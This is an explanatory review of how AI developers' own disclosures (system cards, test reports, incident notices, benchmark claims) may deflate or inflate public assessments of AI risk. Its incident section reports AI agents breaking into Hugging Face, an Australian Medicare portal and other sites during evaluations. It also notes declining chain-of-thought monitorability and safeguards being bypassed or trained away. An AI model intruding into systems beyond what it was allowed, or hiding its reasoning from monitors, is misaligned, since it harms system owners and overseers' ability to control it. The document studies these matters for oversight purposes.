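# Whether Reliance on AI Developers' Own Disclosures Overstates or Understates AI Risk

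## How company statements enter public assessments of AI risk

Developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train general-purpose AI models. An assessor is a person or organization outside those companies that judges, for governments or the public, how much risk the models carry. Developers hold most of the facts that assessors need, so public assessments of AI risk rely on disclosure. Disclosure here means anything a developer reveals about its models, from test reports and incident notices to interviews and securities filings.

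It is not obvious whether relying on developers' disclosures makes AI look more or less dangerous than it is, because critics accuse developers of three different things. Some say that companies hide dangers to avoid regulation. This would "deflate" assessed risk, meaning that the level of risk an assessor reports would be lower than full information would support. Others say that companies exaggerate what their models can do to win customers and investors. This would usually "inflate" assessed risk, or push it above that level, because a model that seems more capable usually seems more dangerous too. Still others say that companies stress danger itself in the hope of rules that suit them, perhaps rules that a rich firm can afford but a small rival cannot. This would also inflate assessed risk. All three accusations could be true at once, of different companies or of one company with several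 audiences.

### What assessors get to see

The standard disclosure document is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. How informative a test result is depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to show its full ability, for example with better prompts, extra software tools or more computing time. If elicitation is weak, a low score can be accurate and still understate what the model can do. An outside test is one carried out by someone other than the developer, using methods the developer does not control, so a test by a contractor who follows the developer's own plan does not count.

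Two international bodies have tried to put all this evidence together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed a panel of 40 experts. The panel issued its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in July, about three months after its first meeting.

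The UN panel writes that AI companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them. Although the law requires some disclosures, it says, government experts mainly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share". It adds that without independent testing like that which regulators require for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

The panel's footnotes support this. The panel devotes two sentences to risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a company promises to hold a model back or add protections. It notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that cross thresholds the developers set themselves, and that nobody outside the companies verifies those thresholds. The six references for these sentences are framework documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and two Anthropic publications about its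 Claude Mythos model. These are the right sources for describing company policy, but they cannot show whether a company measured its model correctly against the threshold, or whether it would have held the model back.

Bengio and colleagues report that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal evaluations, but do not disclose much of this. Some of the reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, though withholding information can also conceal bad practice. Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct what is missing, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out independent replication, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. On biological and chemical weapons, developers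 report results in varying detail or withhold them as too sensitive, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is "unclear whether these evaluations under- or overestimate risk".

Their reference list marks with an asterisk every work that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors were mostly company staff. By this measure, dependence on companies varies a good deal by subject. One chart compares AI models with human experts on tasks relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and all four of its sources are marked documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A similar chart for cyberattack skills draws on four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and only one of those sources is marked. A reader who distrusts companies would have to discard the first chart entirely but could keep most of the second.

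The two assessments are not independent. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the UN panel cites for its passage on developer goodwill. If the earlier report relied on a misleading company figure, the UN panel could easily repeat the mistake. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were also among the earlier report's industry reviewers and could comment before publication, although the writing team kept full discretion over the content.

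### The charge that the UN panel ignored its own warning

A week after the UN panel's report came out, five researchers at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab attacked it on exactly this point. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that a panel cannot call developer self-assessment a structural weakness and then rely on the same evidence "without stating how it corrects for it". In their view independence depends on whose evidence a panel admits and how it weighs where that evidence came from, as well as on who sits on the panel and who pays. They stressed that they were not alleging capture by industry. (Virginia Dignum, one of the five, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

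Their examples are weaker than their argument. They cite benchmark scores and the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months as "developer-produced and developer-adjacent" evidence. But the doubling estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Bengio and colleagues list the METR paper without an asterisk. "Developer-adjacent" is loose enough to cover nearly anyone who works closely with frontier models, and a panel that excluded all such people's work would have little evidence left to review.

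The critics could have used better examples, such as the passage on thresholds or the UN Scientific Panel on AI's account of dangerous cyber abilities. The cyber account rests mainly on Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos and on a post by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, about using that model. In its economics chapter, the panel advises readers to treat headline figures on AI deployment with caution because of "AI washing", its term for false or exaggerated claims about what AI can do. It attaches no such caution to the cyber material. The panel may have had good grounds for trusting the cyber claims more, but it does not give them, and the critics were complaining about that omission.

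The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it depends on what others have measured. If only the developer has access to a model, an assessor who rejects the developer's evidence can say nothing about that model, and readers may well take the silence as reassurance. This gives the panel a reason to use company evidence, but does not excuse failing to say how much weight it gave that evidence.

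The UN Scientific Panel on AI's published statements about its independence concern its members more than its evidence. When announcing its report, the panel (2026) described its members as independent of any government, company or institution, and according to the report, each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. But a member with no ties to any company may still have only a company's figures to work from. Tucker and colleagues propose five reforms, of which a published method for assessing evidence would help most with this problem. The other four are graded statements of confidence, records of the panel's deliberations, declarations of interest backed by a conflict-of-interest committee, and pooled funding.

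In September 2026, the UN Scientific Panel on AI released a later brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel distinguished what the incident shows from what more capable agents might do. This is useful, but it is different from grading sources by who produced them. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

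### Where a company's statement enters the estimate

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. To see what a company's statement does to an assessment, it helps to split that further, into four parts: what the model could do, how likely it is that a user or the model itself sets about doing it, how well safeguards stop the attempt, and how many openings there are. As a rough formula,

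risk = exposure × likelihood × ability × (1 − safeguards)

Exposure is the number of occasions on which harm could start. Likelihood is the share of those occasions on which someone, or the model, attempts to cause harm. Ability is the expected damage from one unhindered attempt, and safeguards is the share of attempts that protections stop. Assessors mostly argue in words and seldom multiply these factors, but their reasoning follows this structure.

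Three kinds of company statement enter public assessments of AI risk. A capability claim is about what a model can do. A danger claim is that a current or future model could cause serious harm. A safety claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards contain it.

| Part of the estimate | Company statements that feed it | Effect of overstating it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to cause harm | Capability and danger claims: benchmark scores, product announcements, studies of help to attackers | Raises assessed risk |
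| Likelihood of an attempt | Reports of misuse by customers; tests of how the model behaves when left to itself | Raises assessed risk |
| Strength of safeguards | Safety claims: rates of refusal, filters, banned accounts | Lowers assessed risk |
| Exposure | Numbers of users and deployments; limits on who gets access | Overstated use raises assessed risk; overstated limits lower it |

Some of the most alarming evidence about what AI models can do comes from the companies that develop them. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Early uplift studies on biological weapons had small samples and found little or no effect. A later one found that models stripped of their safeguards gave substantial help with stand-in tasks, compared with internet access alone. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 as the source for this finding.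 A study from outside the industry makes it harder to dismiss that result as marketing. It found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Troubleshooting is a narrower skill than helping with a weapon, but the two results point in the same direction.

The likelihood of misuse is harder to check from outside, because only the developer can see what customers ask of a closed model. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with humans stepping in only at critical decisions. Exaggeration in such a report would raise two terms of the formula, since the report describes both what a user tried and what the model managed to do. A developer can also understate misuse without being dishonest. If it looks for misuse carelessly, it will find and report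 little, and an assessor may take the short list as a sign that misuse is rare.

Assessors also rely on companies' numbers to measure exposure. The UN Scientific Panel on AI cites OpenAI's report that ChatGPT is approaching a billion weekly users, and notes that no provider publishes a comparable figure across platforms. User counts are a crude measure because a model that a developer uses only internally has few users but may still have access to important systems.

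Developers often make claims about a model's safeguards in the same announcement as claims about its dangers. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections against helping to make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had no definitive proof that their models had reached a dangerous level of capability, and added the protections as a precaution. An assessor who accepts the whole of such an announcement accepts both a danger claim, which raises assessed risk, and a safety claim, which lowers it. Bengio and colleagues caution that many safeguards in this field have not been thoroughly tested.

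If a company overstates both its model's capabilities and its safeguards, the two errors need not cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt would succeed 2% of the time without safeguards, and that safeguards stop 90% of attempts. Then 2 attempts in 1,000 succeed. If the company claims 4% and 99%, the assessor calculates that 4 attempts in 10,000 succeed, which is a fifth of the true rate, even though the company has doubled the model's apparent capability. If it had claimed 95% for the safeguards, the errors would have cancelled exactly, and at 92% the assessor's estimate would have been too high.

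A company that exaggerates its model's capabilities can still leave assessed risk too low if it exaggerates its safeguards enough. Raising the safeguards' claimed effectiveness from 99% to 99.9% cuts the formula's risk estimate tenfold, and claims in this range take the most work to check. If testers make 300 independent attempts to bypass the safeguards and all fail, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of attempts would succeed. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 attempts, all of which must fail.

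## How withholding and weak testing make risk look smaller

Several steps must go right before an assessor can learn from a developer's disclosures that a model is dangerous. Somebody has to run a test that could reveal the danger, with the safeguards off and with enough effort for a low score to be meaningful. The developer then has to compare the result with a sensible baseline and publish it soon enough to matter. A failure at any of these steps can hide the danger, often without anyone lying, and the assessor then underestimates the risk.

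*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the record of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort the ways companies manage bad news about their products into four types. A company can influence what research people do and how (information generation). It can control who sees the results, inside and outside the company (visibility). It can shape how much people trust the evidence and how they interpret it (perceived credibility), and it can avoid admitting that a risk exists (acknowledgment). An AI developer that skips a test acts on generation, and one that withholds a result acts on visibility. Ezell and Bucknall argue that AI companies may have incentives to use these practices. That is a reason to look for them, though a gap in a developer's reporting can also come from haste or a shortage of staff.

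### Tests that nobody runs

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, tabulates the dangerous-capability tests that developers report. The July 2025 edition of its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. The entry for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is "None". Thorough developers also leave gaps. By November, the institute had noted that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risk but neither ran nor commissioned any tests for chemical risk.

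Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company skipped a test or ran it without disclosing it. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined the public documentation of 14 popular image and video generators for any mention of risks to children. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no model card. Among the generators that had one, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety. The paper warns against assuming that missing documentation means missing safeguards.

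### Tests that are too weak

Even when a developer runs a test, it can miss a capability the model has. The model may lack a software tool it needs, stop too early or put a correct answer in the wrong format. Real users can fix such problems, so the low score reflects flaws in the test more than the model's ability.

Measured risk also depends on how many attempts a model gets. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If a company has promised extra protections once a model reaches a 20% success rate, the one-attempt rate would not trigger them, even though the ten-attempt rate is about twice the threshold.

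Which figure deserves more weight depends on the harm. A person breaking into a computer system usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked and can try again with little effort. The one-try figure is more realistic for someone following faulty laboratory instructions, who may lose weeks on each failure and never learn which step was wrong. Averages can also hide how success is spread across tasks. A 5% average over twenty tasks may come from a model that solves each task one time in twenty, or from a model that always solves one task and never solves the other nineteen. With ten tries at each task, the first model's score rises to about 40%, while the second's stays at 5%.

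Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that people could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds much more often. By 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their models a single attempt at tests of AI research skill, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed test reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and gave several examples of scores that changed when the testing method changed.

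| Test | Company's figure | Other figure | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research skill | about 0.15 | about 0.72 (DeepMind's own recalculation) | Several attempts instead of one |
| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, with Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | Probably elicitation; Anthropic says the scores are not directly comparable |
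| One set of Meta's cyberattack tests | 5% | 100% (outside researchers) | Better elicitation |

Stein-Perlman admits he cherry-picked these cases, because companies publish too little for a systematic count. The cases show how large the error can be but not how common it is. He adds that the Meta model did not have dangerous cyberattack skills, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though its test could not support it.

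A test's answer format can also hide progress between models. OpenAI gave its o3 model a virology test in which the model troubleshoots laboratory protocols and picks the one correct answer. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the test's creator, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suspect that scores on the easier version had reached their ceiling. SecureBio's advice appeared only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but OpenAI did not warn readers that the easier format might hide improvement.

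Some testing mistakes make risk look larger. A model can score well from memory if its training data included questions from the test. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that no major developer adequately discloses such overlap. For dangerous abilities, though, poor elicitation is better documented, and it lowers the score.

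### Verdicts without reasons

Stein-Perlman complained mainly about how companies draw conclusions from their results. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. It still concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and did not explain what score would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area, but published six multiple-choice results without human scores for comparison.

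Reed and colleagues added the human scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though one comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of the virology test. Reed and colleagues also compared the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 with a published reporting standard called STREAM. They found no sample question, full account of elicitation or concrete statement of what would disprove the company's conclusion in any of the three. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025.

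One reader of Stein-Perlman's review defended the companies by arguing that tests leave out the long memory and continuous learning that real work demands. If so, a model could beat experts in tests without being much use to an attacker. This may be right, but a company that takes this view is no longer relying on its tests and should say what it relies on instead.

A 2026 review examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its surrounding software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest probability respondents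 could choose was "<50%".

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that that answer is compatible with a 40% chance. Five employees first chose a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four changed to the lowest answer, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR worried that contacting only the people who had given alarming answers could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

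Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original risk report. So weak evidence for a safety claim does not mean that the claim is false. But an assessor who repeats "very low" as though the survey had established it makes the risk look smaller than the survey can justify.

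### Testing the safeguarded model

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses most of the dangerous questions in a test will score badly, and the score will reflect its refusals as much as its knowledge. For this reason, developers following the STREAM standard should state which safeguards were active during a test.

An assessor who does not know whether a model was tested with its safeguards on can easily count them twice. For example, a model that could answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses 90% of the time would score 6% when tested with its refusals in place (the numbers are invented). An assessor who mistakes the 6% for the model's underlying ability, and then allows for safeguards that stop 90% of attempts, would estimate 0.6%, which is ten times too low. The error grows if somebody can bypass or remove the safeguards. A user might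 find a prompt that gets around them, or a thief might copy the model and remove them. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone with some skill can train the refusals away.

### Lenient baselines

Companies often report marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. This is a sensible measure of what the technology contributes if the baseline is a world without AI. But if the baseline is a rival's latest model, a dangerous model can have almost no marginal risk because the rival's model is already about as dangerous.

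GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, found that some developers include rivals' models in the baseline they use to judge risk (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). Of the 13 developers with a published safety framework in October 2025, at least six referred to risk relative to competitors. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. This approach could let a company weaken its protections because another company had released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI justified it by saying that strict protections on one model achieve little when an equally capable model lacks them. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.

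The argument has some merit, since an attacker will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. But a company that uses it has to know what the rival model can do, how good the rival's safeguards are, and that loosening its own safeguards would add little harm. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of this reliably. A rival's publicity may exaggerate its model's performance, and another company could then use those claims to justify weaker safeguards. Some harms also grow with the number of people exposed. If two popular chatbots give dangerous medical advice instead of one, more people will get hurt, even if the chatbots are similar.

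Small increases in risk also compound. If each new model raises risk by 5% over the best one already available, ten releases raise it by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), yet every developer can truthfully report a small increase. Readers may not be able to detect the cumulative rise, because it is often unclear what a model is being compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline is a world before modern AI or the models already on the market. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's policy for making its assessment of risk depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

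A company can also move the threshold instead of the baseline. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger levels. The panel included several prominent researchers who were already worried about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The index's grades rest largely on public material and what companies choose to disclose, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey.

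### Results that stay inside the company

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what developers leave out, and it covers everyday harms rather than catastrophes. The researchers searched 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject, where 0 meant no mention, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation. They also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models.

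Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64, a gap that exaggerates the difference in diligence. Developers scored 0 for every subject they skipped, whereas an outside paper was generally included because it evaluated one of the subjects. Also, the scores measure detail, so a thorough account of a bad test would score well.

The changes over time are harder to explain away. Developers' average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The quarterly samples are small (four and eleven models), but companies had been able to report these costs and then mostly stopped. One interviewee from a company said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that firms kept quiet to avoid looking bad. Another said that such evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption,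 directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The record on bias is more mixed. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta, Google and Anthropic reported less detail over successive releases, but the average score across all developers was slightly higher in late 2025 than two years earlier.

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. They can test a chatbot for bias without the developer's help, but they cannot tell from its answers how much electricity its training used or what its data labellers earned. Only 8% of the developers' reports covered labour, and outside researchers added little.

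OpenAI was accused of deliberately withholding research in December 2025, when WIRED reported that the company had become reluctant to publish negative findings from its economists, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs and a former Clinton aide known for damage control.

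OpenAI denied suppressing anything. Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. An internal message from chief strategy officer Jason Kwon seems to defend caution more than deny it. He wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as the company putting AI into the world it was expected to "take agency for the outcomes".

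The case against OpenAI rests heavily on anonymous sources, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished study that the company blocked. Friedlander's reply does not settle the matter either, because a larger team can still publish mainly good news. The team recently found that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That may well be true, but an assessor would still want to know what else the team found. When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, left in 2024, he also cited difficulty in publishing on subjects that mattered to him. Cunningham has since joined METR. Not everyone in the industry is reticent about jobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work.

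### Incidents that come to light late

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) entered computer systems without permission. Developers often reported these incidents months later.

Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, told a conference in August that staff learned of the best-known breakout, their models' second escape, only when Hugging Face announced in July that unknown AI models had hacked it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the incident, but Forlini (2026) noted that the company had still not disclosed everything.

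In early September, outside researchers documented another case, in which OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, starting in mid-May. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about the case for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company explained that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared", but conceded that it needed standards for deciding what to disclose. Similarity is a reasonable ground for leaving a case out of a technical paper, but an assessor estimating how often agents misbehave needs to count similar cases. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported new data that put the agents on a dozen more websites.

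The dates are clearest for the breach of a Medicare statistics portal in Australia, because a minister released emails and messages about it to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, collects tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email a day later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach eight days after that.

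Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes him as saying the breach occurred on 18 July, a month later than the date in the released documents. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

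OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach. It took up to 54 days to record the breach, then at least 29 more to send the email. The first delay was a failure to notice the breach, which Australia's own security agencies also missed. The second is harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew about the breach.

OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework on 17 September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four as critical, yet had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its assessment in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach, so the assessment could not have taken it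 into account.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In its September 2026 post *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it said that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless and found no attempt at concealment. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later acknowledged that incidents had gone further than the companies had first said.

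These disclosures were largely voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. A company could therefore legally fix the cause of a similar breach without telling anyone, unless another rule applied.

### Good reasons for silence, and candour despite the cost

Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. Published test questions may end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test, and questions about weapons could help an attacker. Describing a safeguard in detail can show people how to get round it, or give a competitor the results of expensive work. Several of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed also said that reliable methods for measuring social harms do not exist yet, or that their organizations lacked the staff. People who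 find security flaws normally warn the owner of the affected system before telling the public. That would explain why OpenAI did not announce the Medicare breach in August, but not why it waited until September to email the owner.

These reasons do not cover much of what companies leave out. An attacker gains little from knowing how many tries a model had, whether its safeguards were on, how human experts scored, or what result would have worried the company. Reed and colleagues suggest that even one sample question, with sensitive parts blacked out, would help readers judge a private test.

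For material that is too dangerous to publish, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that approved reviewers examine it in confidence. If that is impossible, the developer could still describe its result but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. They concede that developers already do some of this. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a public technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by outside bodies, but Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk report, and outsiders still cannot reproduce its safety claims. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report involved confidential evidence and ended with no redactions, so confidential review can work. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication, so readers cannot know whether a harsher review would have been published.

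Developers also publish findings that embarrass them. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI said its evaluations of its Astra model had found a substantial decline in how much the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes in natural language, can reveal about potential misbehaviour. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to say so. The decline also makes weak tests harder to detect, because testers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it gave up early or held back. The less the reasoning reveals, the more easily a developer could publish a low score in good faith and still understate what the model can do.

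Anthropic's periodic risk reports are another example. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, was sceptical at first but changed his mind. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the August edition contained alarming information the company did not have to reveal, but added the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

Disclosing incidents can make a company look worse than its rivals. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* identifies 24 incidents in public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Treating these counts as a measure of behaviour would make Anthropic's models seem to cause seven times as much trouble as OpenAI's, and developers that publish nothing seem to have no trouble at all. This gives developers a reason to disclose less.

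## How sales and fundraising claims make AI look more capable

Companies are more open about what their models do well, because customers and investors pay for ability. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of about $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth about $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. At that price, investors are paying for models Z.ai has not built yet, and one of the few clues to how good those models will be is how its latest one compares with competitors' models.

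Z.ai said that GLM-5.2, released in June, was the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests, and roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open model for coding, but not that it matched Anthropic's models. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored about 42% and Opus 4.8 about 61%. Even the older Opus 4.6 did significantly better.

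### Favourable comparisons

A company can give a misleading impression without publishing any false numbers. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and compared its own results with DeepSeek's. V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but it looked more like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's tests.

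CAISI reproduced the score DeepSeek reported for V4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. V4 scored 90%, almost level with Opus 4.6 at 91%. On PortBench, however, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek's report is therefore a case of selective disclosure, the publication of true results that favour the publisher. On CAISI's combined scale, V4 trails Opus 4.6 by about 200 points, so Opus has about three times the odds of solving a given task.

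CAISI has its own interest in the results, since it is part of a government that wants American models to stay ahead. It committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them afterwards to embarrass DeepSeek, but it could still have favoured the kinds of test that American models do well on.

Comparisons with rivals also depend on who ran the rival's model. *The novelty exposed*, a 2026 review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that only eight developers had rerun the competing models under one setup, and that 22 reports took at least some rival scores from other documents. A developer that has spent weeks finding the best settings for its own model may be comparing it with a rival that somebody tested carelessly. Settings can affect scores considerably. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and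 scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Readers can rarely check a score against a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Honest testers can differ by that much if they use different settings, so this does not show that developers inflate their scores. But it is hard to find out why scores differ when the settings are missing. For pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders gave about 17% of the basic settings and the developers gave none.

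### The best of 27

A company can also measure many versions of a model and publish only the highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce ratings that companies like to quote. The site let developers test versions privately and publish a rating only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had ten between January and March.

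To see how this inflates a score, suppose that all 27 versions are equally good and deserve a rating of 1200. Each measured rating will be a little off, because only a limited number of people voted. If these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, any one version has about a 2.3% chance of scoring above 1220. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772^27, or about 46%. On average, the highest of 27 such scores is 2.0 standard deviations above the true value:

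expected published score ≈ 1200 + 2.0 × 10 = 1220

The company can then claim to have a model 20 points better than any it actually has. This overstatement grows in proportion to the noise but only slowly with the number of versions. With the same noise, it is about 6 points for two versions, about 15 for ten, and about 25 for a hundred.

Ten points is a realistic amount of noise. Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins overlap and the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes the best of many scores.

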